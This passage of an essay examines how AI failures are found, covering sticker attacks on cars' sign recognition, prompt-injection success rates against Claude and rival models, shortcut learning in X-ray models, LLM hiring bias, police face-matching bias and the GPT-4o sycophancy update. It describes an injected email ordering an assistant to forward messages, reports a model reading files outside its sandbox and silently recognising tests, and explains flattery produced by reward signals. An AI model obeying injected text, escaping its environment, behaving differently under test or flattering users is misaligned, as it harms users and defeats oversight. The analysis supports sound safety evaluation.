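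This academic network only had to name a sign in a picture of that sign, but a car also has to find the sign in the whole scene. Lu and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported that the same stickers did not fool networks that do both. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs.

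That still left open whether the attacks worked on cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) described a much larger test, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 model-year cars from leading brands in the United States and tried to use stickers to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They rebuilt the three published methods that seemed most likely to work on an unfamiliar system. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so the team designed the stickers using two public networks and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

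Of the four cars, one could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both. Combining these with three attack methods and two public networks gave 30 combinations. The team drove each one three times, at 5 mph, across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The stickers worked every time in two combinations, both against the stop sign on the same car, and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to unfamiliar academic networks.

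The laboratory rates were a poor guide to which attacks would work on the four cars. The method with the highest rate, 89.8% in its original paper, failed on all four, although its inventors had used it successfully on an unnamed model of commercial car. One of the two attacks that always worked came from a method that had carried over less than 20% of the time in the laboratory.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works a fifth of the time would fail all three about half the time, so any one of the 28 could still succeed occasionally. But none of the 84 runs in those combinations succeeded, so the low average looks reliable for these cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model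 from each of four.

The team also found a reason why attacks that work on a network may fail on a car. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign's message correctly. Once such a car recognises a sign, it keeps the result until it passes the sign's location. An attacker therefore needs to succeed only once to make the car see a fake sign, but has to succeed at every moment of the approach to hide a real one.

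Suppose the car has k chances to recognise the sign and the attack works with probability p at each, independently of the others. The chances of success for the whole approach are then:

hiding a real sign: pᵏ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With ten independent chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds on only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰), because it must work every time. A faking attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds on 65% of approaches, because it needs to work only once. Real moments are not independent, since a sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19, but more detailed calculations by Wang and colleagues gave a similar result. Some hiding attacks that older measures rated at about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

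But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and the only car the stickers fooled had it. The test also covered only hiding attacks, and based on the arithmetic, fake signs appear to be the greater danger to cars with this design.

The team learned all of this, including the existence of the memory, by watching the cars' displays. They needed the internals of public networks to compute the stickers, but they never saw the internals of a car. An engineer at any of the manufacturers could presumably have told them about the memory, so the opacity here was mostly due to secrecy.

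### Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

Assistants built on language models have a related weakness. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the assistant will read while doing a task for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), which reports the AI company's pre-release tests of the model, gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. If the attack succeeds when the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

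Unlike the pattern on a sticker, a hidden instruction is usually in plain language, and most people who saw it would recognise it as suspicious. But the model receives the user's request and the email's contents as the same kind of text, and has to determine which to follow.

Security firms measure the risk by attacking the assistant many times and counting successes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an Anthropic model from late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some of the tested situations must therefore block almost every attack while others are easy to exploit, a difference that the average for a single attempt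 doesn't show.

An attack's success also depends on what the assistant is doing. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in one coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. With Anthropic's safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts.

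By September 2026, scores on standard tests had improved considerably. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, choosing attacks from public competitions that had worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reported that this model did about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the document.

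A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. When Opus 5 came out earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, and of zero in 129 browser scenarios. It suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem of such attacks in browsers. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its test, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Some test conditions had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

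Attackers who adapt are a harder test. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that improves by trial and error, which it trained on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models and then ran on newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Later it trained a stronger version for longer, on a wider range of attacks. Anthropic published the results of both, as the share of all attempts that succeeded:

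| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The detectors in the last column check incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. They helped Opus 5 a great deal and Sonnet 5 only a little.

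Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but was the worst of the four models against the stronger one. The models were the same in both tests. A buyer who had read only the first column could not have known how far the rates could rise or that the ranking would change.

These rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt, which is why Anthropic calls the stronger version a stress test. In browser tests with the full set of safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. However, those attacks had been written against an older model, so the test was closer to trying a fixed set of attacks than to facing an attacker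 who adapts.

Anthropic runs a filter on Fable 5.1 that passes requests it flags as connected with cyberattacks to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was a safeguard against one danger, but it made the system more vulnerable to the attacks in this test. Testers could discover this without examining the models' weights, but they had to know which model had answered each request. Without that information, they would have blamed Fable 5.1.

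The filter did not pick requests at random. It may well have diverted the most dangerous attacks because they looked like cyberattacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with the easier ones. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune by itself.

### X-ray models that learned the hospital

A model can rely on the wrong thing even when nobody attacks it. John Zech and colleagues showed this in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), which used about 158,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the other two sources.

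Researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. On held-out images from those two sources, its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.931. On images from Indiana it was 0.815. Part of the reason is that a model can do well on the combined data without using any signs of disease. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUROC of 0.861, because nearly all the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy patients come from the NIH. A network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital system was right more than 99.9% of the time.

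The researchers tested whether a network that can identify the hospital also uses that information to diagnose pneumonia. They selected training images so that the two sources either had the same rate of pneumonia or had rates that differed tenfold. With the tenfold difference, the model did better on new images from those two sources than it did with equal rates, but no better on images from a third hospital, in Indiana. The extra accuracy had come from recognising the source.

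The researchers then used heat maps, a form of post-hoc explanation, on the network that identified the hospital. The corners of the images were especially influential, and in some images the network had picked up a metal token that technicians place beside the patient. The maps explained how a network could recognise a hospital so easily, but the evidence that the shortcut affected diagnosis came from the earlier analysis of outputs.

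Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee relied more on explanations in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, many teams had trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections also distinguished COVID-19 patients from the rest. The three researchers rebuilt such systems, which did very well on held-out images but much worse on images from other hospitals.

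Feature attributions for these networks often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a second network to redraw an X-ray so that such a system would classify it as positive or negative, and found that the changes included markings. They then moved markings from one image to another by hand, and the predictions shifted. This last step matters most because it directly tested whether markings affect predictions, which the attributions had only suggested.

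Their paper contains one of the better arguments for looking inside a model. Testing at a new hospital is the usual recommendation against shortcuts, but some shortcuts work there too. If sick patients everywhere are more likely to be X-rayed lying down, a model that recognises the position will pass the external test and fail only when practice changes. An output test could still expose the shortcut, for example by comparing sick and healthy patients in the same position, but somebody would first have to suspect that position mattered, and an attribution can raise that suspicion when nobody has thought of it.

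These networks date from 2018 to 2021. A hospital today is more likely to build on a large model that someone else trained on many kinds of images, which changes where a shortcut can enter.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Unsupervised learning trains a model without labels, often by teaching it to represent similar images in similar ways. Others can then build on the model, for example by training a small classifier on top of it to detect one disease. If the original model relies on a shortcut, every system built on it may inherit the problem.

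Kauffmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts using explanation methods they had developed for the purpose. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements of the people around it. Researchers use the name for models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons.

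The researchers' methods build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a model's output and divides it among the units that produced it. For example, if a unit's score of 6 came from inputs of 4 and 2, the first gets two-thirds of the credit and the second a third. The method repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. A model trained without labels may not give an answer such as "pneumonia", so the researchers explained why it rated two images as similar, tracing the similarity to pairs of regions, one in each image.

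In a medical example, a model could treat two X-rays as similar because of writing on them rather than anything in the lungs. A disease classifier built on such a model can look accurate overall and still make many more mistakes on images from one source than from another. The team also examined factory inspection models that learn what normal products look like and flag defective ones. Some of these relied on fine-grained noise in the images and became less reliable when the images were resized differently. A factory might make this change in a routine software update without expecting it to affect inspection.

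The researchers blame much of this on how the models learn, not only on faulty data. The X-ray shortcuts reported in 2018 would have largely disappeared if the hospitals had had equal rates of pneumonia, but balancing labels doesn't help when a model is trained without them. To avoid the problem, developers have to change the training method or remove the unwanted features from the finished model.

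An earlier experiment, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), gives a better idea of how common such shortcuts are. It used images in which people had marked the defective pixels, so the researchers could check whether a model that correctly flagged an image had responded to the defect or to something else. Every model they tested sometimes relied on the wrong part of the image. Because each model did this in a different way, combining several reduced the problem and improved the results.

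Both papers use the word "widespread", which calls for some caution because it rests on explanation methods that the researchers designed, and the theorems on attributions show that a plausible heat map can mislead. The factory example is stronger evidence, because the explanation pointed to fine-grained noise and the model then did worse when that noise changed. A wrong explanation would probably not have led to a correct prediction like this. An ordinary accuracy test had not revealed the problem, though, so the output test that did came only after the researchers had looked inside the model.

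### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

Testing for bias is simpler in one respect, because the tester usually knows which groups to compare. It can still go wrong if the test differs too much from real use.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to invite applicants to an interview. They varied only the name on each résumé, using names typical of Black or White candidates and of men or women, and compared how often the answer was yes. Any systematic gap therefore had to come from the names. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and several whose weights anyone can download, from the Gemma and Mistral families. As of late 2026, all of these models are several generations old.

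Earlier studies had found that a sentence telling the model not to discriminate could remove such gaps. This still worked when the model was given only a résumé and a job. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, significant gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in the interview rate, despite the instructions against bias.

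Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Most past research on hiring discrimination examined gaps in the other direction. An auditor who checked only whether a model disadvantaged Black or female candidates would have passed all of these models.

It is unclear why the added context has this effect. One guess is that text about a company's values makes the model imitate how it expects such a company to hire, but the instruction to be selective also had an effect, and it contains nothing about values. Asking for only the top 10% may put many more applicants near the borderline, where a small preference is enough to change the answer.

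Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but Karvonen and Marks found that this reasoning gave no sign of racial bias even when the final decisions differed by group. The same was true when they removed the names and left only subtler clues, such as which college a candidate had attended. Each explanation could look reasonable to a recruiter, who would see the unfairness only by comparing many decisions. The written reasoning is another output of the black box, so reading it is no substitute for examining the computation behind it.

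For a remedy that did not depend on wording, they turned to the models' internals. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers fed the models simple artificial examples that differed only in race or gender and took the difference between the average lists for the two groups. This difference gives a direction, u, along which the model seems to represent the attribute. Taking u to have length one, h·u measures how far a given list lies along it. The method, called affine concept editing, moves every list to the same neutral value c on that direction and leaves the rest unchanged:

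h′ = h + (c − h·u)u

Suppose the average value is 4 for one group's names and 2 for the other's. Setting c = 3 changes the value to 3 for both a résumé at 4 and a résumé at 2, so later layers cannot use this direction to treat them differently.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and below 1 in most. It also worked in realistic settings very different from the artificial examples used to find the directions, and the models did nearly as well as before on general tests. Access to internals clearly helped here, and the comparison with prompts is useful because both remedies were tested in the same situations.

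The edit requires the model's weights, so an employer who uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it, and the results for edited models come only from the downloadable ones. It also removes only attributes that somebody has listed. Race and gender are obvious candidates, but an employer might not think to look for a direction representing a regional accent, a disability or a gap in employment, even though the model might be using one of these.

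Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias by changing names and counting answers, not through internal analysis, although the paper recommends interpretability. Anyone with access to the model can use this method. Earlier studies used it too, but their scenarios were too simple to reveal the bias.

### Somebody has to think of the test

Well-designed output tests can show that a sticker stops a particular car from recognizing a stop sign, or that changing a name changes who gets an interview, without any theory of how the network works. But in each case someone had to suspect the problem, or at least choose the conditions that would reveal it. The hiring models were just as biased before anyone pasted in the careers page that exposed the bias.

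Developers run and publish different tests. In a comparison of documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for tools, coding, computer control and browsing. OpenAI reported results only for connections to other services, using known attacks and giving a single overall score. Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since reported, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, that this model is much more robust to jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its rules. Success against jailbreaks does not imply success against prompt injection, where the user is the victim.

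Even a developer who tests widely will miss some problems. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners caught the model reading files beyond the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The partner then found that the previous model, Fable 5, had used the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught this and other recent incidents. It also describes very rare behaviours as an inherent limit of testing. For example, if a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time.

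Internal analysis can sometimes get around this limit. Anthropic examined the same model's internals and found signs that it recognised some tests as tests without writing this in its answers, so reading the answers could not have revealed it. But the company had seen this in earlier models and knew to look for it. The attributions for the COVID-19 networks are a better example of discovery, since they highlighted the letters in the corner before anyone had proposed a test for them. Even then, a person had to look at the bright patch and realise that a letter in the corner has nothing to do with a lung infection.

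## Audits and incidents in systems already in use

Audits and incident records can cover the organisation using a model as well as the model itself. The organisation picks the settings, trains the staff and decides whom to tell when something goes wrong. Face matching by British police is unusually well documented because a national laboratory measured the bias and journalists obtained documents on how police chiefs responded.

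### How police search for a face

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. When officers have an image of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security or doorbell camera, a trained operator can use software to compare it with these photographs. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results.

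The software gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the photographs that score above a chosen threshold as candidates. With a low threshold, the list will usually include the right person, if the database has a photograph of them, but it will also include strangers who look similar. Raising the threshold removes the strangers, but sometimes removes the right person too. The hit rate is the share of searches that find the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return at least one candidate when the person is not in the database.

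*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, tests version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the version used in the national database. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups, Asian, Black and white women and men. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and some were teenagers from the Police Cadets. The collection included the volunteer's own custody-style photograph in 3,513 searches and left it out in 3,914.

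| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

If police run 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, with the threshold at 0.80, they should expect 0.4 searches with a false lead if those people are white, 40 if they are Asian, 55 if they are Black and 99 if they are Black women. The figure for Black men is 4, so neither ethnicity nor sex alone accounts for the pattern. The rate of false leads was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over about 42 (0.1%).

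The figure for white volunteers is much less precise than it looks. Its standard error is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if every false match came from a single volunteer. The often-repeated claim that the software is about 100 times worse for Black women than for white women therefore rests on very few errors. But chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between white volunteers and the others (p < 0.001). Even if the true rate for white people were ten times the measured one, the rate for Black people would still be about 14 times as high.

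A wrong match puts at risk the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the camera image. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would wrongly appear as the top candidate if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of these wrong top candidates but only about 1% of arrests in the figures the laboratory used. White men made up 29% of the wrong top candidates and 69% of arrests.

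Real searches differ from the test in ways that could raise or lower the numbers. The national database is about 100 times larger, so it contains many more people who might resemble a suspect, and images from street cameras are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. The test collection also had equal numbers from each group. If the national database roughly mirrors arrests, it has around 13 million photographs of white men and 190,000 of Black women, which is over 400 times as many white men as in the test but only about six times as many Black women. White suspects would then have far more lookalikes than in the test, and the gap could be narrower.

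The tested software may also not be a neural network, although nearly all competitive face-matching products of recent years are. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes police face matching as machine learning, the wider family of methods that includes neural networks. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* identifies the algorithm as B12, but neither the article nor the laboratory specifies its type. The case is therefore good evidence about how institutions handle opaque software, but slightly weaker evidence about deep learning.

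### The threshold that went up and came down again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, reports, based on police papers, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the change the following month.

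At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. Whether this was a serious loss depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. The laboratory's figures allow a rough check. If m is the share of suspects who are in the database, then

share of searches with a candidate = m × hit rate + (1 − m) × false positive rate

At a threshold of 0.80, a share of 56% implies that m is about 0.55. Raising the threshold to 0.90 should then have reduced the share to about 51%. Even if police had started at 0.70, the same calculation gives about 32%, still more than double the 14% they saw. Real searches must therefore behave quite differently from laboratory searches.

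There are two likely reasons. The huge database may have been producing wrong candidates in a large share of searches, in which case the higher threshold mostly removed false matches. Or blurred camera images may give low scores even to correct matches, in which case police lost good leads. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24 and got 57 positive leads, or 1.5%. If that is typical, most of the possible matches in the 56% produced no useful lead. But forces may count leads differently, and even a correct match can fail to help an investigation. The police could have settled the question by following up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed.

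With a higher threshold, the software would still have worked better for some groups than others. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the hit rate was 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. The software would therefore have missed Black suspects in the database more often than Asian or white suspects. Missing a suspect does less harm to innocent people than a false lead does, though it matters to the victims of the crimes.

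The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office had written that the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, more than a third of searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false lead.

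### Who knew about the bias

The Home Office published the test results on 4 December 2025 but had warnings long before then. Its own tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. According to a minister's written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), the department received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024. According to another, *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025), officials agreed the testing contracts that same month.

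Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the problem only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* quotes a statement from the elected commissioners who oversee police forces. They acknowledged that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said "that is more by luck than design".

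The Home Office replied that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at every candidate, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and both must look for other evidence before they act. The police had reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

The laboratory tested only the software, so its results cannot show whether these human checks work. The checks may fail even if everyone follows the rules, because the software searches millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's, and a wrong candidate will usually look very similar. An operator's agreement that the two faces look alike is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the candidate had come from another source, such as a neighbour's tip.

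### What changed in 2026

The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog's summary of a *Guardian* article, some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and needed further enquiries, and some did not always look for enough other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings are direct evidence against the Home Office's assurance that human review happens at every step, although they do not establish how often the checks fail.

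The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had expected operational tests of the replacement early in the year, but in 2026 Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* described the new national matching service as still in development.

The replacement comes from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs and found a range of thresholds at which the software made no errors of either kind for any group. Differences between groups appeared only outside that range. For example, at a threshold so low that 5% of searches gave false leads, the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over about 42. A perfect score also means that the test was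 too easy to reveal the software's limits. The test cannot show how well the algorithm will perform on a grainy image and 19 million faces, or whether police will stay within the error-free range if they think they are getting too few leads.

In March 2026 the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) described audits of police forces, including one of database searches at Leicestershire Police, and said that lessons for all forces would follow later in the year. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, announced plans for a law on police face matching and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

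### Secrecy more than scale

Secrecy caused most of the harm here, of the sources of opacity that Burrell distinguished. The laboratory found the bias by counting outputs and did not need to see inside the software. The threshold is a single number that anyone can understand. The people in charge knew about the bias and a setting that reduced it, but the regulator and the public did not.

An interpretable model might have helped explain why the false positive rate was so much higher for Black women than for Black men, though it would not have changed who was told. No one has publicly explained the difference. If an engineer could have seen that the software relied on, say, hairstyle or the darkness of the image, Cognitec might have fixed the fault sooner. But it would have been easier for the Home Office to compare products and pick a fairer one, which it could have done without understanding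 how any of them worked. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the bias, and the Home Office was still using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* describes an earlier laboratory test of a different supplier's algorithm, which found no group differences in searches of this kind.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

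As of November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. In the United States, face matching has played a part in more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's, relying mainly on a match between an image of the suspect and Dillon's photograph. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

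The software proposed the wrong man, and the police made a separate error by treating that result as proof and arresting him. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, emphasizes the error by the police, who took candidate results as grounds for arrest instead of leads to check.

The software's part may not count as an error. If police set no similarity threshold, the software always returns the most similar faces in its database. When the suspect is not in the database, every face returned is wrong, however good the software is. The list shows only who looks most like the suspect, but the officers read it as identifying the suspect.

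Even with a threshold, the chance that a match is correct can differ greatly between groups. Suppose one suspect in ten is in the database and the British laboratory's rates at a threshold of 0.80 apply. In 1,000 searches for white suspects, about 99 would find the right person and fewer than one would produce only a false lead, so a match would almost certainly be correct. In 1,000 searches for Black women, about 99 would find the right person and 89 would produce only false leads, so a match would be correct barely more than half the time. An officer who sees only the word "match", or a high similarity score, cannot know this.

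A false match can also lead to further evidence that only looks independent. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches, after software matched a dim still from a shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. Before the arrest, they showed a set of photographs that included his to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor picked him out. This did little to confirm the match, because the contractor was making much the same comparison as the software, which had selected Williams because he resembled the thief. When the ACLU settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or on a photo line-up that directly followed one.

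The opacity of the model probably contributed a little to these arrests. A system that showed which features matched, and how common they are, might make a weak match easier to recognize. But the police in Jacksonville Beach could have checked Dillon's alibi without knowing how the software works. Police can also follow Detroit's rule without access to the model, and that rule would have prevented Williams's arrest.

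### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

People knew about the fault in the police software and kept it quiet, whereas OpenAI's own tests missed a fault in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model agree with users far too readily. It praised bad ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the failure a few days later in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The model is now several generations old, but few companies have described a failed release in so much detail.

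Developers train such a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but the company concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

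A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins:

honest: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

flattering: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

If user ratings count for half of the score, the honest answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. Training now pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody asked for it and both signals measure something reasonable.

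Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the new version with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

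The one warning came from expert testers who try out each model by hand, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good scores, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a number.

Here the model's opacity did matter. The engineers knew which reward they had added, but nobody could look at the new weights and see that the model had learned to flatter users. A readable model of the same ability might have revealed this, but nobody had one. The testers could have found out much more easily with a few dozen prompts, by describing a foolish business plan to the old and new versions and comparing the replies. The institution was also partly at fault, because it had a warning from people and no rule for how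 much weight to give it.

Other developers could read OpenAI's account of the incident and add a test for flattery to their own release process. This benefit had little to do with interpretable models. Developers would have learned much less if the company had only announced that it had fixed a problem with the model's personality.

### Robotaxis that passed school buses

In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, because its cars could drive past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. American law requires drivers to stop for such buses. The recall covered the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already sent out an update in November, so no car had to go to a garage.

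The warning to Waymo came from outside the company. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally, the school district had recorded Waymo cars doing so about 20 times since the start of the school year. The district continued to report violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

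Outsiders cannot easily tell what kind of fault this was. The neural networks that process camera images may have failed to recognise the lights and the stop arm. Or the cars may have recognised them and then planned badly, for example by treating the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle after a short wait. Each fault would need a different remedy. Waymo's engineers can probably tell which it was, because self-driving systems usually log the objects they detect, so the public's uncertainty is mostly due to secrecy.

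A readable intermediate step would be more useful here than in the other cases. If a log contains the entry "school bus, stop arm out" and the car drove on anyway, the engineers know at once to look at the planning. That speeds up the repair, and it would let a regulator check the company's explanation. The log would not necessarily have prevented the first violation, because it helps only once someone looks at the right moment in it. Before the reports from Atlanta and Austin, the company apparently had no reason to search for school buses that its cars had passed.

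### What incident reports cannot show

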